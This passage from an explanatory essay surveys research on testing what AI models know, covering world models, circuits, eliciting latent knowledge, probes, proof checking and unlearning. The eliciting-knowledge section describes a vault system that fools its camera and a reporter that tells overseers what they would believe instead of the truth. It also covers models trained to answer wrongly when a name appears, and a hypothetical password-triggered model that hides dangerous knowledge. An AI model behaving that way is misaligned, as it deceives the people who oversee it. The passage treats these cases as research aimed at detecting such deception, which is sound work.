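Claude also uses the last-digit route outside explicit sums. The same feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when Claude predicted the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998. Its arithmetic therefore relies on a general component, although Claude combines it with a rough estimate that would not be enough alone.

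### From Othello to Manhattan

Some claims of understanding concern a whole system of facts, such as a map. To test whether a network has a world model of such a system, researchers often use games because they know every rule and position. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained networks, now known as Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The networks nearly always predicted legal moves, and the researchers could use probes to read the positions of the pieces from the networks' hidden states. When they edited the board represented in those states, the predicted moves changed accordingly.

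Legal moves alone are weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

They therefore proposed two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the network should allow the same continuations after both (compression). If they lead to different positions, it should recognize which continuations are legal after one but not the other (distinction). An Othello network trained on artificial games did well on both tests. One trained on championship games did badly, although the two networks had looked similar on the older tests. When the researchers forced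 unexpected moves, the network trained on artificial games still played almost perfectly, while the other failed immediately.

Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. They represented the streets as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way connections, and trained networks to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from shortest routes calculated with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and a third from 91 million random walks. All three predicted a legal next turn almost every time, and 96 to 99 percent of their complete routes were valid.

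But even the random-walk network scored only 0.50 out of 1 for compression. The researchers also drew the map implied by its routes between 6,400 pairs of places. They used real streets wherever a route fitted them and added a false one only when they had to. The map still had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate, and the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

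### A correct map inside

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network, which has 1.5 billion weights and had done best on the stricter tests. They computed a direction for each intersection by averaging the hidden states from rides passing through it and subtracting the average for all rides. At the best layer, these directions identified the taxi's current position with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of the intersections.

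To test whether the network used this information, they "teleported" the taxi. They subtracted the direction for its real intersection, added the direction for another intersection one turn from the destination, and checked whether the network chose the turn that would reach the destination from there. It did so in 93 percent of 200 sampled cases, compared with 8 percent when they used the directions for random intersections and never without the edit.

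The researchers tested streets by inserting an intersection, feeding in a turn and seeing which intersection's direction grew most. The correct intersection ranked first for 76.6 percent of streets and in the top five for 93.3 percent. Probes trained to predict the next intersection were right for 89.2 percent of legal turns at intersections left out of training. The recovered map is therefore very good but not perfect. The network also had a "compass" that represented the direction of the destination. Removing it left the turns legal but made distant destinations very hard to reach.

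Beckmann and colleagues traced the illegal turns to the process that locates the taxi on this map. The network packs the directions for thousands of intersections into a small part of the hidden state, so they overlap. This usually does little harm, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions. But if the signal for the true position is weak, noise can make the signal for a wrong intersection stronger, and the network then chooses a turn that is legal only there.

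Vafa and colleagues' tests made this more likely. The places in their map-drawing test were typically 32 turns apart, compared with 9 in training. The network made an illegal turn on 8.5 percent of these rides, often when it was far into the ride and still far from the destination, a situation that almost never occurred in training. The control with random errors couldn't reveal this because it was based on the assumption that if a network had a correct map, its mistakes would be spread evenly.

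The low compression score had a similar cause. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, with both routes in each pair leading to the same intersection. The network represented the correct shared position in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. When they moved the destination further away without changing the routes to the intersection, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

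As a final check, they strengthened the signal for the correct position after every turn. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, success in their version of the detour test from 63.1 to 71.9 percent, and compression from 0.524 to 0.691. These improvements support their explanation, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed.

The network trained on random walks is the one with the good map. The table compares the three kinds of training. Its first two columns come from Vafa and colleagues, and the others come from Beckmann and colleagues. Teleporting counts as successful for an intersection if it worked in more than half of the trials.

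| Training routes | Compression | Valid routes when 10% of turns were random detours | Intersections the network represents reliably | Intersections where teleporting worked | Next intersection predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 8% | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 3% | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% |

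For the two networks trained on shortest routes, the internal evidence mostly agrees with Vafa and colleagues' verdict, although both had a working compass. For the third network, their map was a poor guide to what was inside. Under their formal definition, though, a network has recovered the map only if it can produce every valid route and no invalid one. This is a test of behaviour, so the third network still fails it, however good its internal map is. Someone choosing a taxi system would care about that failure, while a developer would want to know that the network has the map but doesn't use it properly.

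Developers can also change how a network is trained. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained networks to predict several steps ahead and to match the hidden states those steps would produce. They report that these networks produced more valid routes and recovered better from disturbances. Among the networks Beckmann and colleagues compared, though, the choice of training routes made the biggest difference.

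### Where a fact is stored and where it can be changed

If an intervention at some layer changes an answer, that does not necessarily mean the model stores the relevant knowledge there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this inference with 652 facts known to GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights.

To locate a fact, they used a method called causal tracing. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original hidden states at a few layers and see how much of the probability returns. If it rises to, say, 0.6, the effect is:

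(0.6 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.65

A large effect suggests that the restored states carry the fact. Hase and colleagues compared this effect with the success of ROME, a method that edits the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, and close to zero at most other layers. If facts were best edited where they are stored, the correlation should have been positive.

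On average, ROME achieved 99 percent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and more than 96 percent at every other tested layer except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent. A likely reason is that every layer adds to the same hidden state, so a strong enough edit at one layer can outweigh what another contributes.

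A successful edit therefore shows that editing a layer can change the answer, but not that the layer stored the fact. This doesn't undermine the diagnosis experiment, which tested whether Claude used a representation of preeclampsia, not where it stored its knowledge of the disease.

### Several circuits for one task

A model may also have no single circuit for a task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They searched for a small set of connections that could do this with every other connection switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

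Both sets of connections produced the right name every time. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared 96. Across 20 searches, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one set, but only 11 appeared in every set.

From these 11, Chen and colleagues picked out three that were right 86.7 percent of the time by themselves. Removing any one of the three from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31 percent, so the model depends on them as a group. The researchers could still find working circuits without the three if they treated sentences that begin "John and Mary" separately from those that begin "Mary and John".

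The study shows that each circuit can do the task alone, but it is less clear how much each contributes when the whole model is running. When the researchers removed the first circuit and left everything else on, accuracy fell to 46.2 percent, roughly chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. The second circuit therefore doesn't simply take over when the first is removed. Either the 96 connections the circuits share matter a great deal, or the rest of the network interferes.

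### Understanding as sound circuitry

Queloz and Beckmann want a definition of understanding that allows for all this. They use "sound circuitry" for features, connections and circuits that match the parts of a subject that matter for a task. The match must not be accidental, and the computation must make use of it, so that the model would answer reliably if this circuitry determined the output. Soundness is a matter of degree and always relative to a task and a range of cases. On Queloz and Beckmann's definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if sound circuitry is:

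1. present somewhere in the model,
2. recruited, meaning that the case activates it,
3. recruited correctly, so that the model applies it to the right situation, and
4. in control of the output.

When the taxi network makes an illegal turn, it fails the third condition because it has the map but puts the taxi in the wrong place on it. On this definition, it doesn't understand what it is doing then. Other models fail the fourth condition. Daking Rai and colleagues found models that got bracket-matching problems wrong because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 percent.

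Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which depends on how accurate and general its circuitry is, from the hold of that understanding, which depends on how reliably the circuitry determines the output. Shallow understanding with a firm hold and deep understanding with a weak hold both lead to patchy results, so a test score can't separate them. A model without sound circuitry needs more basic training, but one that has sound circuitry and doesn't use it may need only fine-tuning or more reasoning tokens.

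They also warn against the localisation fallacy, which is to find a sound circuit for a task, notice that it is inactive in some other case, and conclude that the model doesn't understand that case. Another circuit may be producing the answer, as in GPT-2. But the inactive circuit is no longer a reason to trust the answer, so the checker has to find out what produced it.

The heuristic exclusion fallacy is concluding that a model doesn't understand because a crude shortcut contributes to its answer. Claude's estimate of "near 92" is crude, but combined with the last digit it gives the right sum. Other shortcuts are a problem, such as GPT-2's reliance on actors' names in film reviews. A checker can distinguish problematic shortcuts from harmless ones by changing what the shortcut relies on. If the model's verdict flips, as GPT-2's often did, nothing else in the model is correcting for the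 shortcut.

This definition could excuse any failure, since a defender can always say that sound circuitry was present and something else interfered. Supporting that claim takes the kind of evidence gathered in the taxi study, where researchers found the map, showed that the network used it, and reduced the errors by strengthening one signal. Nobody has published such evidence for GPT-4o's failure to write rhymes that it could explain (the "Potemkin understanding" case), so the claim that it had a sound procedure for rhyming remains a guess.

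### How much researchers can trace

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even those graphs cover only a small part of what Claude was doing. The method copies the attention patterns without explaining them, so it misses any step that works by changing them. They found one such step when Claude produced the opposite of "small" in French. So if a disease is missing from a graph, that is weak evidence that the model didn't represent it.

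A graph also covers only one prompt. An experienced person can usually understand one in an hour or two, not counting the experiments needed to confirm their interpretation. To support the claim that a model can tell adrenal failure from pituitary failure, a checker would need graphs and interventions for many patients, including unusual ones. Anthropic made the method available for models with public weights in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*), but a hospital that uses a commercial model still has to rely on the developer for this work.

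Most of the detailed results come from networks much smaller than today's leading models, some of them trained on a single task. Queloz and Beckmann reply that these results prove what such networks can learn, and that larger networks tend to generalise better. That makes it plausible that a leading model has sound circuitry for a subject, but a checker still has to establish that it does and that this circuitry controls the answers being checked.

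In all these studies, the researchers also knew what they were looking for. They could compare the taxi network with a map of Manhattan, and Claude's diagnosis with a medical textbook. If a model had worked out the mechanism of a disease that no doctor understood, the model's features might be just as clear, but researchers would have no textbook to compare them with.

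## Checking knowledge that the checker lacks

Suppose a model recommends a treatment for a disease that no doctor understands, and predicts that the patient's blood tests will return to normal. The treatment might cure the disease, or it might correct the blood tests while the disease gets worse. To predict the tests, the model may have had to work out which will happen. A doctor could ask the model which it will be, but couldn't check the answer, because no textbook covers the disease and the tests will look the same either way.

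### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by operating the vault's many locks and devices. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect.

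The predictor could hardly get that video right without predicting that the thief will block the camera, so it seems to have the information that the diamond is gone. The problem is how to make it report this. Adding more cameras would help for a while, but a system that searches for videos that look good would also find ways to fool the new cameras.

Christiano and colleagues list signs that together would be strong evidence that a model knows something, though they don't define knowledge formally. The question should be about something concrete, and the model should be able to predict how people use the relevant words. Some feature of the model's computation should also track the fact, and its predictions should improve because of this tracking. The requirements about tracking resemble Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions of accuracy and use.

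### Two reporters with the same training score

An obvious solution is to add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Researchers would train it on situations simple enough for people to label with confidence, and hope it also answers honestly in harder ones.

But this training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's computation represents the diamond and converts it into "yes" or "no". A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and answers with that.

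| What happens | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door locks and the thief gives up | yes | yes | yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | no | no | no |
| The thief tapes a crooked photo over the camera | no | no | no |
| The thief feeds the camera a perfect fake image | no | no | yes |

The two reporters disagree only about the perfect fake, which people can't label correctly. If it isn't in the training data, both reporters get a perfect score, so nothing in the data favours the translator. If it did get into the data, people would label it "yes", and training would favour the simulator.

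Researchers could get better labels by asking a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then say what really happened. A reporter that imitated an ordinary observer would fail on these cases. One that imitated an observer who checked for every trick a person could think of would get them all right, but it would still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody knows.

### Penalties for the wrong reporter

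Since both reporters can fit the data equally well, Christiano and colleagues consider adding a penalty based on how a reporter works, such as a penalty for complexity. A simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, while a translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones.

This favours the translator if the predictor is small. But the size of the simulator depends only on the people it imitates, while the dictionary can grow with the predictor. Suppose, using invented figures, that the simulator takes 1,000 units to describe. If the predictor represents whole objects, a dictionary of 200 units might be enough, and the penalty selects the translator. If the predictor represents individual atoms, the dictionary needs rules for which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond in a room. If those rules take 5,000 units, the penalty selects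 the simulator.

Another option is to penalise inconsistent answers about similar situations. For example, in two nearly identical robberies, the thief might steal a diamond and hide the theft behind a fake screen, which later rips in only one of them. A simulator would report a theft only where the screen rips. That is suspicious, because the rip doesn't affect whether the diamond was already gone.

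The counterexample is a reporter that works out which set of answers would look consistent to the people checking it. This could require a lot of computation, perhaps more than honest translation. But the amount depends mostly on how the checkers reason, so honest translation could again require more computation if the predictor is large enough. Christiano and colleagues consider this argument far from conclusive, and think that some consistency check may give the honest translator a lasting advantage.

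"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects a method if there is one plausible situation in which it fails, because the goal is to find methods that will still work on far more capable systems. The report's counterexamples therefore don't show that a reporter trained on easy questions would become a simulator in practice. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at perhaps 50 percent.

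### Models trained to err on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested how real models behave when their answers can't be trusted. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice, and to make a particular mistake if it contained Bob. For example, when a prompt with Bob's name asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, the model had to answer yes if the city lies east of Greenwich and no otherwise, so it would place Sydney in the north and New York in the south.

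The researchers trained probes only on hidden states from Alice's prompts, then applied them to Bob's. In Alice's prompts the truth and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either. A probe that had learned to predict the model's answer would repeat Bob's mistakes. Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but those in later layers sometimes tracked the model's answer.

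To summarise the results, Mallen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts a probe recovered:

share recovered = (AUC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on the last layer with correct labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUC of one trained there with Bob's wrong labels in Bob's prompts. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap. In a harder test, closer to the vault, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe's AUC 0.79:

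(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.76

The published figure, calculated before rounding, is 75 percent.

They also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without finding the right ones. They recorded the usual pattern of probe scores across the layers for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case departed from it. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95. The detector was probably responding mainly to the mistakes rather than to the different name in the prompt, because it did noticeably worse on sets of questions where Bob's prompts had little effect on the models' answers.

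These experiments show that a model can keep information about the truth while giving false answers, and that a probe can find this information without any labelled examples of the false answers. They are weaker evidence about the vault, because people knew the right answer to every question. A probe for a well-informed person's answers would have scored as well as a probe for the truth, so the experiments can't show which of the two the probe found.

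The mistakes were also added late. The models had learned about cities and arithmetic in their main training, and a short fine-tuning then taught them to associate an error with a name, which probably left most of the original knowledge in place. For most of the tests, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead, the share that the best method recovered in the hard test fell from 76 to 69 percent, excluding the largest model. A model that had learned to mislead people throughout its training might be much harder to read.

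An experiment closer to the vault case would use labels from people who make mistakes. For example, researchers could train a probe on diagnoses that medical students were confident about, then test it on cases that regularly mislead students but not specialists. Mallen and colleagues mention a similar design by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and the experts. If the probe agreed with the specialists, it would be detecting something other than the students' beliefs. It might still be detecting what specialists believe, and an experiment that uses specialists' answers as its answer key cannot rule that out.

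### Elicitation without labels

The method of Burns and colleagues, which looks for consistency between "yes" and "no", seems better suited to the vault because it needs no labeled training questions. In their hard test, Mallen and colleagues found that it recovered 54 percent of the gap when they fitted it only to Alice's easy questions. When they fitted it to all the questions, as its inventors intended, it recovered only 15 percent. A related method, which looks for the largest variation in the difference between a statement and its negation, fell from 54 to 36 percent with the same change. Bob's mistakes also follow a consistent pattern, which these methods may have found instead of the truth.

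In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it, as in the party game Taboo. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt. They recovered it by converting hidden states from earlier layers into token probabilities, and by examining which features were active. Neither technique needs statements labelled true or false. However, methods that used only the model's replies also worked, so the word wasn't very well hidden.

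*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an alternative personality inside the model to reveal what the main one knows. As a reporter, this personality could have better access to the hidden states than an outside probe has. But people can reward only the disclosures they can check, so it could become a human simulator too.

Researchers still use an answer key to test a method that needs no labels. *MechELK* (2026), for example, tests its method partly on 1,200 factual questions and models trained to answer them wrongly, and counts how often the recovered answer matches the known one. A high score would be a reason to try the method on questions without known answers, but it wouldn't show that the method works on them.

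### Descriptions of hidden states

A probe can detect only what researchers trained it to detect. A second model that describes the target model's hidden states in words might reveal something nobody had thought to ask about. Researchers copy the hidden states into this describing model, which then answers questions about them. But the describing model also has its own knowledge. If the hidden states reveal that the prompt mentioned the United States, it can answer "dollar" to a question about currency whether or not the target model knows that the United States uses the dollar.

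*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests two such methods. Patchscopes copies the target model's hidden state at one token into a describing model, usually without any training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) copies the hidden states at every token into a describing model fine-tuned to answer questions about them. On six kinds of fact, with Llama 3.1 8B as both target and describer, LIT was right 64 percent of the time and Patchscopes 38 percent. The same model was right 64 percent of the time given only the text of the prompt and the question.

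Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the prompt from the hidden states. An ordinary Llama model that received only the reconstructed text did about as well as LIT. Success on these questions therefore doesn't show that a description contains anything beyond the prompt and the describer's own knowledge.

To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers invented people with made-up countries, foods, drinks and hobbies and fine-tuned models on their biographies. The table gives the average accuracy over six attributes. The last two rows come from a larger set of people, with at most ten possible answers for each attribute.

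| Which model had learned the invented facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 35% | 24% |
| Only the describer | 37% | 27% |

When only the describer had learned the facts, the target did not contain them, so faithful descriptions of it should have scored zero. Guessing among a few familiar answers could explain part of their actual score, especially for Patchscopes, which gets many attempts at each question. But the descriptions were no more accurate when the target had also learned the facts, so there is no sign that they conveyed the target's knowledge.

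The zeros in the top row are weaker evidence against the method than they seem. Even a probe trained directly on the target's hidden states averaged only 25 percent on the larger set, so those states may have contained little readable information about the attributes. The researchers also used small models, and a larger describer might do better. They suggest testing descriptions on questions that the two models answer differently. If the describer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's hidden states, the description probably reflects what the target knows.

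A checker who doesn't know the answer needs this kind of control even more than one who does. Suppose a describer reports that a medical model has found a new cause of a disease. The idea may have come from the describer rather than the model, and the checker cannot tell which from the fluency of the description.

### Checking the result instead of the system

A checker can sometimes verify a result without knowing anything about the system that produced it. In July 2026, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian Magazine reported in *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture is that any polynomial map can be reversed if it meets a certain condition on its derivatives. Anyone with algebra software can check a counterexample by confirming that the map meets the condition and sends two different points to the same place.

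Longer arguments need a proof checker. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a proof, found by an internal Claude model, that settles the invariant subspace problem. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that in a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation maps some line through the origin into itself. The problem asks about a similar property in infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces, which have well-defined lengths and angles. The question is whether every bounded linear transformation on such a space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. Claude constructed a transformation that maps no such subspace into itself.

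*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the proof from its Lean source files. Three proof checkers accepted the proof. The auditors also compared the formal statement with the original question, because a proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. This comparison mattered because mathematicians had found similar counterexamples in the 1980s, but only in more general spaces. The audit confirmed that the new theorem is about Hilbert spaces. Readers can therefore conclude that two 2023 papers claiming the opposite are wrong, even if they can't find the mistakes in them.

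As with the Riemann hypothesis, none of this shows how much the system understood. Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines of Lean and follows an argument that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor had published. A proof checker would treat a translation of a known argument, an original idea and the result of a blind search the same way. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a step-by-step explanation of Claude's construction, so people can understand that proof, but the explanation is only indirect evidence of what Claude understands, because Badea wrote it.

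The proof checker can still help test Claude's understanding by marking its answers to follow-up questions. For example, a person could ask Claude whether the theorem would remain true without the word "closed". It wouldn't, because if you start with any vector other than zero, apply the transformation repeatedly, and collect every finite sum of multiples of that vector and the results, the transformation maps this collection into itself, and the collection is never the whole space. Go Check Yourself proved this in Lean as a control. Someone who couldn't follow the original proof could ask Claude many such questions, require formal answers, and have the proof checker mark them. This would test whether Claude meets Woodward's requirement that someone who understands can say what would happen if things were different.

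The approach requires a formal statement and a formal proof. Without them, people have to read the argument themselves, which can be hard. Quanta Magazine quotes the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid calling a nearly 100-page paper on the six-dimensional sphere, written with Claude, "so poorly written". In medicine, a clinical trial is the nearest equivalent to a proof checker. A trial of the treatment for the mysterious disease would help only if it measured whether patients recovered. A trial that measured only their blood tests would have the same weakness as the vault's camera.

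### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

A checker who lacks some knowledge can also try to learn it from the system. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. Its victories show that it chooses good moves, but not what it knows about them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's hidden states for concepts that strong players could learn.

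The researchers compared the hidden states along AlphaZero's preferred line of play with those along worse lines it had considered, and looked for directions that separated the two. They then kept only concepts that were both teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version's moves improved in other such positions. A concept counted as new if its direction fitted AlphaZero's own games better than it fitted human games.

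Four grandmasters then took part in a three-stage study. They first chose moves in positions that involved the concepts, then studied similar positions along with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally chose moves in positions they hadn't seen before. Schut and colleagues counted a move as correct if AlphaZero would play it.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
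|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but the samples were tiny. The percentages are consistent with 12 positions per test for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, who would then have solved only one more position than before. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the format or from noticing that AlphaZero often prefers surprising moves. Researchers could test this by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's moves in positions unrelated to the concepts and seeing whether they improve as much.

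The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero, so a grandmaster who learned one of its mistakes would get credit for it. In chess, someone could check further by playing on from the position after each move to see which gives better results. If the grandmasters' new choices also won more often, that would be good evidence that they had learned something true about chess that AlphaZero already knew.

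This route reaches only what people can learn, because the filter for teachability removes everything else. It is unclear how much that leaves out. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as "alien". If they are, the dictionary that a direct translator needs would be much harder to write. But the deeper layers may contain less information about the centre because the network has already used it to choose its move.

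## Showing that a system does not know something

Failing to find knowledge in a system doesn't prove that the system lacks it. For example, a network may have a chess concept that a probe fails to find. One success that guessing and outside help can't explain is enough to show that a model knows a fact, but even many failures show only that the methods tried didn't work.

Developers claim that their systems do not know certain dangerous, private or copyrighted material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes automated filters that removed sensitive personal information from a model's training text. Filters miss things, so this does not establish whether the model can still produce a particular person's address. The uncertainty matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall them.

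### What a thousand failures show

Suppose a checker asks a model the same question n times with random sampling, and it never gives the right answer. If each sample has an independent chance p of success, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p for which that chance is 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system fails every one of n independent attempts, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 3/n. The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded from 2.996. After 1,000 failures and no successes, the success rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. If a million people sent the same prompt, up to about 3,000 of them might get the answer. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million failures with no successes.

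The bound applies only to that prompt and those settings. A checker could instead try 1,000 prompts drawn at random from what users ask. This would bound the success rate for ordinary users, but not for someone who searches for a prompt that works.

A model may have the right answer stored even if it never gives it. For example, a developer could program a chat service never to pick the token "Berlin". The model's weights would be unchanged, and it could still say that Germany's capital lies on the Spree. The Volvo bus question is a less artificial case, where a probe ranked the right answer first although the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts.

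A single correct answer can also mislead. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday and guesses dates at random has a 94 percent chance of being right at least once in 1,000 tries. The checker has to test whether the right date comes up more often than the others.

### From better prompts to fine-tuning

When a system fails a question, the easiest next step is to try a better prompt. When Calderon and colleagues included each fact's original context in the prompt, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95 to 98 percent of the Wikipedia facts. With that context, they could supply obscure facts almost as often as popular ones, but on ordinary questions the gap often exceeded 25 points. A wrong answer about an obscure fact is therefore poor evidence that a leading model lacks that fact.

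The checker can then let the model reason. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning helps models recall even single facts that require no intermediate steps, including some they would otherwise almost never produce. Part of the benefit comes from the extra computation, regardless of what the reasoning tokens contain. The rest comes from writing down related facts, which makes the right one easier to retrieve. If the model still fails, more failed samples will lower the upper bound on its success rate.

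Probes are a stronger test, but they read hidden states, and a fact stored in the weights may not show up there unless the prompt activates it. Deeb and Roger (2024) give an example in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Probes did badly on models trained with RMU, a common unlearning method, yet people could still extract the supposedly removed answers. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues propose examining the weights themselves by converting parts of them into the words they promote. Roger, in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, is wary of relying on such tests when developers have designed an unlearning method to pass them, and puts more faith in fine-tuning.

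### Recovered knowledge and new knowledge

Fine-tuning can teach a model the fact being tested. If a model names Berlin after being trained on the sentence "Berlin is the capital of Germany", its answer doesn't show whether it already knew the capital. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by fine-tuning on some of the unlearned facts and testing on others.

They count information as removed only if the fact leaves no trace in the weights. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the weights after unlearning should have come out the same, apart from random variation in training. In symbols, if Y is the answer and U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, the mutual information between them must be zero:

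I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Nobody can measure this directly for a large model, so they estimate it as follows:

1. Choose facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of major events.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Fine-tune the model on four fifths of the facts (628 questions).
4. Test it on the remaining 157.

Fine-tuning on the first group should undo any general habit of withholding such facts. If the model then answers questions about the second group, it must already have known the answers.

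Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods, mostly on Llama 3 8B. One trains the model to make the facts less probable, one (RMU) disturbs its hidden states when the forbidden subject comes up, and one trains it on wrong answers. They compared each unlearned model with the original:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

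For facts that Llama had learned in its main training, the rate was at least 88 percent with every method. That figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing gives 25 percent on questions with four options. If the original model scored 75 percent and the unlearned model 66, the rate would be 88 percent, but the unlearned model would have kept only 41 of the 50 points above chance, or 82 percent. Correcting for guessing hardly changes the conclusion. On the dates of events, accuracy after fine-tuning stayed high even when the researchers applied RMU so strongly that the model's score on other subjects fell to 25 percent.

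The results differed for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35 percent for the other two methods, so those models answered fewer than 35 percent of the questions correctly, not far above guessing. Roger explains in his post that the first version of the birthday data listed some names more than once with different birthdays, and that the result changed when he and Deeb corrected it. They now warn that tests on facts added late in training may make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

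The birthdays also allowed two controls. A model that had never learned them reached at most 31.2 percent after fine-tuning on the first group, so learning some birthdays helped little with the others. This control is hard to repeat for real events, because almost every general model has been trained on text about them. For the second control, the researchers stored birthdays in the first half of a model's layers, then trained only the second half to suppress them. Accuracy fell from 98 to 35 percent. Fine-tuning on some of the birthdays raised it to 83 percent on the rest, so the test can detect knowledge known to be present.

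The test can still miss some of what a model knows. If a model hid each fact in a different part of its network, exposing some facts might not expose others. Roger also imagines a model that recalls dangerous information only when the prompt contains a password. If such a model could also resist fine-tuning, the test would wrongly indicate that the information was gone.

### What later tests have found

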